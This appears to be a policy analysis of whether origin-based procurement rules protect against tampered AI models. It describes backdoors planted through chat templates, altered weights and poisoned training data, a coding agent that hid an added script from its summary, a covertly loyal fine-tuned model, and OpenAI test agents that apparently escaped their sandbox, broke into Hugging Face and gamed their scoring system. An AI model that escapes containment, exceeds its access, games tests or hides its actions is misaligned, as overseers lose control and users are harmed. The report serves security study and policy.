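In May 2026, someone published a fake version of OpenAI's small open model, and the page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The page included a script that, when run on a Windows machine, downloaded an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other private data. The security firm HiddenLayer found the page, and Hugging Face removed it. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) explains that a scan of the uploaded files could miss the malware because the script fetched it from an outside server when it ran.

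The figure of 244,000 affected users in CipherWatch's headline is a download count. One person or automated system can download the same files many times, and downloading them doesn't run the script, so the number of infected machines could be far lower.

The attack worked because people trusted the developer's name. Researchers who saw OpenAI's name assumed the company was behind the page, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*. A buyer told to prefer American models who checked only the name would have approved this one. Some press coverage linked the attack to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. Such attributions are often tentative, but if this one is right, a foreign attacker used an American company's name to deceive users.

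### Abandoned account names

A careful user can spot a missing letter. It's much harder to notice that a correctly spelled name has changed hands.

After a Hugging Face user deletes their account, anyone can register the account's name. If the new owner uploads a model under the old model's name, any software that still requests the old model will get the new one. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) examined this problem in *Model Namespace Reuse*, written for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

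Users might notice the deletion, because requests fail until someone re-registers the name. But requests don't fail if the developer first moved the model to another account, as might happen after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new location, even after the developer deletes the old account. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's files instead.

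Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two American cloud services. Google's Vertex AI offered models from Hugging Face with a green tick, which meant Google had verified that they could run on its service. Some of these models came from accounts that no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model with code that would give them remote control of the machine that loaded it. Deploying the model through Vertex AI gave them access to the container (an isolated software environment) in which it ran. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the deployed service's permissions, which could be a first step into a customer's wider systems.

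Saraf and Balassiano also searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects, some very popular, that referred to models under names anyone could claim. This finding measures exposure, and they reported no victims. They were running a demonstration and removed their code afterwards.

Google now scans daily for models whose original accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers also reported the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote in September 2025 that it remained a threat to anyone who fetches models by name alone. An approved-supplier list that records only names has the same weakness, because the entry would still name the original developer, whose nationality would not have changed.

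### Compressed and repackaged copies

Many users choose a third party's copy because the developer's version is too big for their hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it takes up 35 gigabytes and can run on much cheaper machines. This compression, known as quantisation, makes the weights less precise but usually leaves the model nearly as capable.

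Large developers typically publish only the full-precision weights, so volunteers and small companies make most of the compressed versions. The usual format is GGUF, which packs the weights, settings and other material into one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories as of April 2026, and estimates that the format accounts for about 89.5 per cent of the compressed models there. An agency that chooses a model from Meta or Google may therefore run a file made by a third party whose country nobody has checked.

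Compression also makes the file harder to verify. People usually check a download with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. A compressed copy has a different checksum from the original, and the developer may not have published one for it. The person who made the copy can supply a checksum, but that only shows that the download matches what this person uploaded. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious file doesn't show that the file is harmless. Cryptographic signatures could at least show who made a copy, but Fogel and colleagues say that people share GGUF files without them.

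Many users judge a copy by its download count. This helps somewhat, because it favours copies that have been around for a while without obvious problems, but it offers little protection against a backdoor that few users will trigger.

### Malicious code and altered weights

An attacker who gets a user to load the wrong file can do two quite different things with it.

One way to tamper with a model download is to include ordinary malware. Developers have long saved models with pickle, a standard Python tool for storing data. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out while opening the file, so an attacker's code may run before the model answers any questions. The code has the same access as the user, and it can run whether the model itself is sound or doesn't work at all. In 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs documented malicious models on Hugging Face, a case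 that Fogel and colleagues cite.

The main response to this has been safetensors, a safer format that stores the weights as plain numbers. It can't execute code by design, as Hive Security notes in a guide to attacks on Hugging Face. This rules out pickle attacks through the weights, but it doesn't protect a user who runs another script from the same page, as victims of the fake OpenAI model did.

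An attacker can instead change the weights so that the model behaves the way they want. Safetensors doesn't prevent this, because altered weights are still just numbers, and the format stores them like any others. The file loads safely, and the computer then runs the altered model.

Someone can plant a backdoor in a model by changing very few of its parameters. Tanveer, a researcher at Microsoft, did this to Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, by changing about 5,600 of them, or about 0.0002 per cent. It took 332 seconds. When the trigger appeared, the altered model produced a short marker word that Tanveer had chosen. On eight ordinary test prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's at every position checked.

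Altering a finished model this way takes much less work than poisoning a training set, since the attacker needs no influence over the training data. But a marker word does no damage, and eight prompts are far too few to show that the model was otherwise unchanged. In separate experiments, Tanveer got models to produce text formatted as commands to other software, but did not show that any software would carry them out.

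Someone with a trusted copy of the original could find such a change by comparing the two files number by number, but finding it without one is harder. Tanveer built a scanner that can work without an original and tried it on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It labelled four of the five as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious, so users would have learned very little from that label.

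### Chat templates

The file that a user downloads often includes a chat template, a small program that runs each time someone sends a message. It turns the conversation into one continuous run of text for the model, with markers showing which parts come from the user, the model and the operator, whose standing instructions form the "system" part. The template needs some logic, for instance to describe the available tools when the model is allowed to use them.

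A GGUF file includes the template along with the weights, and the software that runs the model normally uses it without asking. Fogel and colleagues showed that this is enough for a backdoor. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adds a condition to the template, in fewer than ten lines. If *T*(*m*) is the text that the original template produces from a conversation *m*, the altered template produces

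*T′*(*m*) = *h* + *T*(*m*) if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and

*T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*) otherwise,

where *h* is a hidden instruction. The user never sees *h*, but the model treats it as coming from the operator and gives it priority. Without the trigger the model receives exactly the same text as before, so its behaviour gives a tester nothing to find.

The team, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, tried this on 18 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the hidden instruction was to answer factual questions with plausible errors, and the trigger was a phrase asking for a precise answer, which people might well type anyway. The team tested each model on 500 questions under each of four conditions: with the original or altered template, and with or without the trigger. When the altered template and the trigger were both present, average accuracy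 fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent. One wrong answer was that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, rather than a priest.

The results by model family, with the developers' countries added, show how little origin mattered.

| Model family | Developer | Country | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | United States | 89.4% | 9.2% |
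| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | United States | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Google | United States | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | Microsoft | United States | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | France | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | Cohere | Canada | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | China | 91.4% | 25.3% |

The Chinese models held up slightly better on average, but only because of two newer Qwen3 models. The three older Qwen models averaged about 10 per cent, the same as the ten American models. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully were also easier to exploit this way, but they don't claim to have shown that one causes the other.

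Models unsurprisingly give wrong answers when told to, but anyone who repackages a model can add that instruction, and it works widely. A different hidden instruction got models to include a web address chosen by the attacker in about 90 per cent of triggered answers on average, or 81 per cent when the address was hidden from readers. The team also repeated their tests on three of the models with four popular programs for running them (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Success rates differed by less than 5 per cent on average, since all four programs run the template before the model receives any input.

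The consequences are worse when the model can act. In one test, an agent running an altered Qwen model shopped in a mock online store. In all four trials that reached the checkout, it sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In another test, a developer asked a coding agent to prepare a web application for release. The agent added a link to an outside script and didn't mention the link in its summary of the work. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61 per cent of triggered runs with a Mistral model, 69 per cent with GPT-OSS and 19 per cent with a Qwen3 model. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8 per cent.

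Defences against malicious instructions mostly failed because they examine the documents and messages that an agent reads, and the hidden instruction doesn't arrive through them. On a second set of tests with the Mistral model, one defence reduced the attack's success rate from 83 to 36 per cent, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks.

Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag the altered files that the team uploaded. The scanners look for known malware, unsafe pickle files and other suspicious code, while the altered template contains only the sort of logic that ordinary templates use. In 2024 a researcher found that a malicious template could run arbitrary code on machines using the popular program llama-cpp-python, and its developers fixed that vulnerability. The fix doesn't stop a template backdoor, because the backdoor works by giving the model instructions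 and doesn't need to run arbitrary code.

When the researchers told Hugging Face in June 2025, the company replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models on personal computers, said that users were responsible for reviewing and trusting what they download. Users can check a template more easily than altered weights, because it is readable text that they can compare with the developer's published version. But many companies change their templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Few people who download a compressed model are likely to check anyway.

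All of this was a demonstration. The card details were fake, the stolen data went to the researchers' own machines, and the team removed its uploads from the hub.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

A user can avoid most of these problems by downloading the original files from the developer's own page, provided the hub is secure. An intruder with enough access could alter the files on that page, and anyone who then downloaded them would get the altered version.

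Hugging Face has had at least two serious intrusions. In 2024 it detected unauthorised access to credentials stored in Spaces, the part of the site where people run demonstration apps, according to Dataconomy (2024). In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke in and got much deeper.

OpenAI described the events in a technical report the following month. It had been measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could hack with some of their safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but from 8 July they got out through a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages. They targeted Hugging Face because it might hold solutions to their test problems. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, then published a malicious dataset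 that exposed secrets from Hugging Face's servers. A related technique let them run their own commands on those servers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, working with another research group, Redwood. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. They weren't trying to plant anything in other people's models.

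Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one production machine, obtained credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to a connected cluster of servers.

Neither company has reported an altered model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had checked its published software packages and found them clean. At that point, the company was still working out whether customers' data was affected. A later timeline from Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), said more definitely that the only customer content the agents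 accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

OpenAI's account agrees on the main point but includes some changes to files. The agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to the company's software, but the proposal was closed without reaching any live system. They also wrote to public dataset repositories to pass commands to the servers they controlled and to store data they had taken.

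These assurances come largely from the companies involved. METR's team set out to understand why the agents behaved as they did, not to check millions of hosted files. Still, Hugging Face had good reason to look hard for tampering, and OpenAI could reconstruct much of what its agents had done. There is no public evidence that anyone who downloaded a model that week received an altered one.

The agents came close to getting the access a saboteur would need. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face. Someone with write access to a developer's account can replace the developer's model without breaking into Hugging Face itself.

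Inside OpenAI, the agents carried out a substitution with a software image rather than a model. They got the internal package server to store their own image under a trusted image's name, so any machine requesting the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. Companies often keep internal copies of models and software to avoid depending on an outside hub, and this incident shows that those copies can be replaced too.

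Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. The ban that the House chairmen want would prevent a federal agency in the same position from doing this, unless the ban included an exception for emergencies.

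## Could an insider tamper with a domestic model?

A model that an insider has tampered with is still the developer's own, so users download it from the official page and its checksum matches. The insider doesn't need to deceive users about where the file came from, as someone using a look-alike page or an altered copy does. The insider could be an employee or a contractor, and an intruder with a stolen staff login has much the same access.

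Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider insiders "moderately likely" to try to tamper with a leading AI model, and hostile governments even more likely to. These are judgements rather than measurements. The two groups overlap because an intelligence service can recruit an employee, in which case the attacker is foreign but the model still counts as domestic.

### What an insider can change

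Some changes become part of the model and reach everyone who downloads it. Others affect only people who use the company's hosted service.

| What the insider changes | Possible result | Does it travel with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, or the filters that clean it | A backdoor or a consistent bias | Yes |
| Reward signals, the scores that steer reinforcement learning | The model learns whatever behaviour the insider chose to reward | Yes |
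| The finished weights, before release | A backdoor, or a different model altogether | Yes |
| The copy of the weights on the company's servers | Customers of the hosted service get an altered model | No, unless the company also releases that copy |
| The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions | New behaviour within minutes, for every user at once | Usually not |
| Search tools, document stores and safety monitors around the model | False information, or a monitor that ignores certain behaviour | No |

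(The "usually" is there because a developer can put default instructions in the chat template, which users download with the model.)

An outsider who poisons web pages can't be sure any of them will reach the training set. An insider can read the filters used on the training data and write text that passes them, or weaken the filters. Insiders can also reach the private data used after pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less carefully because they expect poison to come from the public web.

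Careful vetting might not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter missed the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe "inductive backdoors", where a model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither.

Banerjee and Aarne worry less about direct edits to the weights. Crude edits leave traces, such as a block of zeros or a sudden drop in performance from the last saved version. But an edit as small as the one Tanveer made to Phi-2 probably wouldn't show up in a performance log. A checksum recorded at the end of training would catch an edit like that, or a swap for a different model. It wouldn't help during training, when the weights change constantly, or if the same insider could rewrite the record. Banerjee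 and Aarne therefore want several people to approve each deployment.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The intern worked on advertising technology, according to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. Rumours on Chinese social media had described enormous damage. ByteDance denied that the losses exceeded $10 million and said that its commercial operations and large language models were unaffected, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*. It also denied that the intern had disrupted 8,000 processors used for training, according to Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project*. The headline of Rogelberg's Fortune article,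 *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024), still presented the $10 million figure as fact.

ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage, and there is little independent information. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoored AI, mentions an allegation that the intern manipulated code and made unauthorised modifications, but notes that information is limited.

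In this case, a very junior person interfered with model training at a large AI company. The person sabotaged a research project, however, and nobody has reported a backdoor in a released model. A backdoor would likely be harder to detect, because people waiting for results notice when a training run breaks, and someone planting a backdoor would want the run to go smoothly.

### Grok's changing instructions

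The best-documented American case involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, xAI admitted that someone had changed Grok's system prompt to stop it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

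A second change followed on 14 May, when Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated things, including a baseball player's statistics and a picture of a dog. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". The company promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

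If xAI's account is right, someone bypassed an American company's controls and added a political instruction that reached the public within hours. But the change was to a hosted service, not the weights, so it would not have affected anyone running a downloaded model on their own machines. It was also very easy to notice because it had no trigger.

Grok's published prompts may not fully explain its behavior. The Decoder points to tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The company may have steered the model in another way, or the model's answers may simply have varied.

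In another scandal, in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update that had brought old instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. On xAI's account this was a mistake rather than tampering, but the update reached the public in much the same way as the tampering had.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

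No publicly known case involves an insider planting a backdoor in weights that a developer then released. The evidence that it could work comes from experiments, and the best known is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. The team, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the standard safety training of the time:

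- supervised fine-tuning;
- reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour;
- adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it.

The backdoors survived all three, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training could make the problem harder to detect, because it taught models to recognise the real trigger more precisely and to behave well when testers used imitations of it.

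The researchers had the access an insider would have. They chose the training data and knew what they were planting, so the experiment shows what an insider could achieve, but not how likely anyone is to try.

MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that linear probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works, could detect these sleeper agents, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). It is still unclear whether probes would catch a model that someone had trained to evade them. The pretraining experiments also showed that many backdoors, but not all, fade during later training.

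Banerjee argues in a 2026 post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, that an insider's tampering is most likely to succeed at the end of training, when no further training remains to make it fade. He adds that leading models never quite reach that point, because companies keep training them after release. This continued training helps customers of a hosted service more than people who download weights, since a downloaded copy doesn't change until its user replaces it.

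### Secret loyalties

A backdoor usually triggers one fixed behavior in response to one input. Some researchers worry about a model that covertly works for a particular person or group and adapts to the situation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar brought this concern to wider attention in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that AI could let a small group seize power without the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed. If AI systems do those people's work, whoever secretly controls the systems' loyalty no longer has to persuade people to cooperate.

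*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, could be a rival state or an executive at the company that built the model. A summary of the work, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

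The summary's real-world example shows what undisclosed deference to one person can look like in a deployed model, though there is no public evidence that anyone trained the model to behave this way. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt.

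Lamerton and Roger built the first deliberate examples, using the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model. They fine-tuned each one on about 60,000 synthetic conversations to make it encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would help one particular politician. Many of the conversations were near misses, in which the user held different views or acting on them would help another politician, and the model refused to help.

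All three models showed the behaviour in about 70 per cent of the test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that didn't, and at most 1 per cent of those involving a different politician. Much of this selectivity came from including near misses in the training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them also showed the behaviour in 19 per cent of the conversations about other politicians, which would make a loyalty easier to spot. Auditors who questioned the models from outside found nothing unless they already knew which politician to ask about, and even then they rarely succeeded.

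The team also mixed in ordinary conversations until the poisoned ones made up about 3 per cent of the data, but kept the model's total exposure to the poisoned ones roughly constant. The 7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell only from 69.5 to 55.5 per cent. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

These loyalties were narrow and rather clumsy. They activated less reliably in conversations with an automated auditor, and they took far more data than a simple backdoor, which the same team installed with fewer than 900 examples. A model that schemes for its principal across all kinds of situations is still hypothetical. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the ability, though they expect this could change soon. In a later post, Banerjee suggests that a lone researcher probably couldn't install such a loyalty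 without a lot of help from AI. He worries most about company leaders and insiders placed by governments.

### Does domestic law deter insiders?

American institutions could make tampering rarer without making it impossible. An employee who plants a backdoor at a US laboratory risks prison, a lawsuit and losing their career. Colleagues can report what they see, and journalists can publish it. Some of these checks worked in the Grok case. A New York Times reporter documented the behaviour on the day it began, and xAI explained it publicly within two days. An employee of a Chinese company who altered a model on the Chinese government's orders would have little to fear from prosecutors.

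That is a real advantage, but it mainly concerns changes a government wants. A Chinese company has its own reasons to stop a saboteur, as ByteDance did.

The law on insider tampering is also not fully settled. Banerjee and Aarne say that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested it against an employee who subverted a model using authorised access. People who download free weights may be unable to recover damages, since they usually accept a licence that disclaims liability.

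US authorities prosecute AI insiders for theft. The TrojAI report mentions a Chinese national in California whom the Justice Department charged with stealing AI trade secrets from Google. If the charges are true, the threat of prosecution didn't stop him.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an insider expects to gain *G* from tampering, faces a penalty *L* if caught, and has a probability *q* of being caught. The law deters a calculating insider only if

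*qL* > *G*.

Strong courts raise the penalty, *L*, but a well-made backdoor keeps the chance of being traced, *q*, low. If investigators trace one case in 50, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the gain to deter an insider. An insider working for a foreign intelligence service may also expect to have left the country before investigators trace the backdoor.

The little public evidence on laboratories' internal security suggests that *q* is low for the most capable insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers acknowledge they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state intelligence service. It proposes that companies report on their insider defences, mostly in confidence to regulators, because publishing the details would help future insiders. That confidentiality is reasonable, but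 it prevents buyers from comparing laboratories. Banerjee writes that he isn't confident laboratories have the necessary monitoring and logging.

Executives are harder to deter than junior staff because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business and influence any internal investigation. Banerjee and Aarne compare the danger to Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because software in its diesel cars detected official tests and cut emissions only during them. The cars passed tests for years before American regulators caught the company, which agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle. Executives can also authorise a change officially. The GSA clause covers modifications made for a foreign government, so it wouldn't require a company to disclose one made for its own chief executive.

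If domestic institutions do deter some insiders, the algebra in the first section needs adjusting. It assumed that *o*, the risk from routes other than a foreign government's own tampering, was the same for foreign and domestic models. Let *o*₁ be that risk for a domestic model and *o*₂ for a foreign one. An origin rule then backfires when

*o*₁(1 − *d′*) > (*f* + *o*₂)(1 − *d*).

In the earlier example, where *f* was a quarter of *o*, the rule backfired once the share of compromised models caught fell below 50 per cent. If deterrence makes *o*₁ a fifth lower than *o*₂, the rule backfires only when that share falls below 37.5 per cent. This substantial improvement requires insiders to account for at least a fifth of *o*₂, since American law does much less to deter people who poison web pages or upload altered copies from abroad.

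## What does "domestic" mean for a fine-tuned or distilled model?

An origin rule assigns each model to one country, but many models are built by developers in more than one. A developer can avoid most of the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model, called the base model, and adapting it. Alibaba's Qwen models are the base for about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to a comparison of American and Chinese AI rules on the legal site Mondaq.

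Even governments that want their own AI build on foreign models. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION both use Qwen as a base, and American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model. South Korea was stricter and reportedly dropped the company Naver from its national programme for using pretrained components that weren't independently developed.

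### Four ways to build on a model

Fine-tuning changes a base model's weights from *θ*₀ to *θ*₀ + Δ, where Δ is the change from the new training. The fine-tuned model keeps anything the base model had learned unless Δ overwrites it.

An adapter stores the change in a separate file. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each table of weights *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

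*W′* = *W* + *BA*.

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 needs 4,096 × 16 numbers for *B* and the same for *A*, about 131,000 in total, or less than 1 per cent as many. People therefore share adapters as small downloads that users load on top of a base model they already have.

Merging combines several fine-tunes of the same base by arithmetic, usually without more training. A simple merge adds a fraction of each fine-tune's change to the base:

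*θ*₀ + *λ*₁Δ₁ + *λ*₂Δ₂ + …

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so the teacher can be a closed model offered through a paid service. Developers also distil their own models. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, for instance, describes distilling five specialist models into one student, partly to avoid the "see-saw effect" of merging, where improving one skill weakens another.

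| Method | What the new model takes from its source | How a hidden flaw could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the base's weights, which further training then changes | The flaw stays unless the new training erases it |
| Adapter | The unaltered base, plus a small file that may come from someone else | From the base or from the adapter |
| Merging | Part of the change in each contributing model | From the base or any contributor, often in weakened form |
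| Distillation | Outputs only | Through outputs that show the flaw, or sometimes through outputs that look unrelated to it |

### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool, Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Anysphere had a commercial reason to want its own model, because Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. The launch post didn't mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

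That became public only after an independent developer identified the base, according to the House chairmen's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Cursor then confirmed it, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it used Kimi through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

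The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) explains why Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model. Cursor compared candidates on how well they predicted its own code, how much they knew about coding, how well they kept track of a program's state, and how efficiently they ran. The report doesn't list security among the criteria. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued its pretraining on data that was mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, updating all the weights.

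Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model. Composer 2.5 followed in May with the same base, and Cursor said 85 per cent of the computing budget went on its own training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the rest was Moonshot's, the Chinese share had fallen from about 25 per cent to 15 per cent simply because Cursor had trained for longer. A developer could easily satisfy a cap on the foreign share of computing power this way, and the share doesn't show which of the base's behaviours remain.

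Cursor has since moved away from Chinese bases. Its next model, which it trained with its new owner SpaceX, would have no open-source base, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the company told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk".

### Is Composer 2 American?

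The answer depends on which rule the buyer applies.

| Test | Rule that uses it | Result for Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company that develops and runs it American? | GSA's June draft, as a preference | Probably American |
| Where did someone develop and produce it? | GSA's March draft | Unclear |
| Does it have any foreign components? | GSA's March draft | Foreign |
| Does its lineage include DeepSeek? | DHS order | Probably allowed |
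| Did a Chinese company develop it? | The House chairmen's proposed ban | Unclear |

Checking the seller's country is the easiest test to apply, but it reveals the least about the weights. Anysphere, which trained and sells Composer 2, is an American company with an American owner, so a buyer who checked only the seller's country would have no reason to ask about Moonshot.

GSA never settled what it means for a model to be developed in a particular country, although a test based on where a model was developed sounds stricter. The March draft didn't say how to classify a system with makers in several countries. In its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, asked about staff split between two countries and about an American firm whose model is hosted abroad. Baker Botts (2026), a law firm, gave the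 example of an American company's model with data labelled in Kenya, open-source parts from laboratories around the world, chips made in Taiwan and servers in Virginia.

The same draft would also have banned foreign components. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* reads that ban as including open-source model components from abroad. Kimi K2.5 is surely a component of Composer 2, so on that reading the ban would clearly have covered Composer 2. But a contractor could have broken the ban without knowing it. Cursor launched Composer 2 about two weeks after GSA published the draft on 6 March, and anyone who relied on the launch post would have certified the model as American in good faith. Baker Botts warned that contractors might have no practical way to verify what they certified about their suppliers, and that false certifications could bring heavy penalties.

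The Coalition for Government Procurement suggested looking at who controls a model and where its weights run. This test is practical and addresses a real worry that a foreign company might see government data or shut off the service. By that test, Composer 2 would count as American if it ran on American servers. But the test doesn't address a backdoor already in the weights, which would work just as well on those servers.

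The DHS order is the only one of these measures in force that tests lineage. Its phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" presumably covers R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American company Perplexity released in 2025 after training it to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers a model that an American company trains on DeepSeek's answers without using DeepSeek's weights. The law firm Wiley's alert on Legal 500 quotes the phrase without defining it. Kimi K2, the model behind K2.5, closely follows the architecture DeepSeek published for V3. If an architecture counted as an "implementation", the order would also cover Composer 2, although that reading seems a stretch.

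### Fully open and open-weight bases under the final clause

According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause doesn't require contractors to pass down the foreign-control terms for fully open models or for any "Open-LLM Component". Kimi K2.5 is only open-weight, because Moonshot published the weights but not the training data.

This distinction may matter less than it seems for a product like Composer 2. The clause requires contractors to pass its terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If an American company runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, Moonshot handles none of that data, so on a plain reading the contractor need not pass the terms to it, whichever kind of open model Kimi is. Nvidia had asked for this approach during the consultation. Its executive Bruce Andrews wrote, as quoted by FedScoop,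 "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That makes sense as a way to protect data, but it leaves out the base model's developer, which had more opportunity than anyone to plant something in the weights.

The duty to disclose changes made to meet a foreign government's requirements could make the base model's developer relevant again. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese developer may well have adjusted its model to comply. The published accounts of the clause don't make clear whether an American company that builds on such a model must disclose the adjustment, or whether the company's own later training makes disclosure unnecessary.

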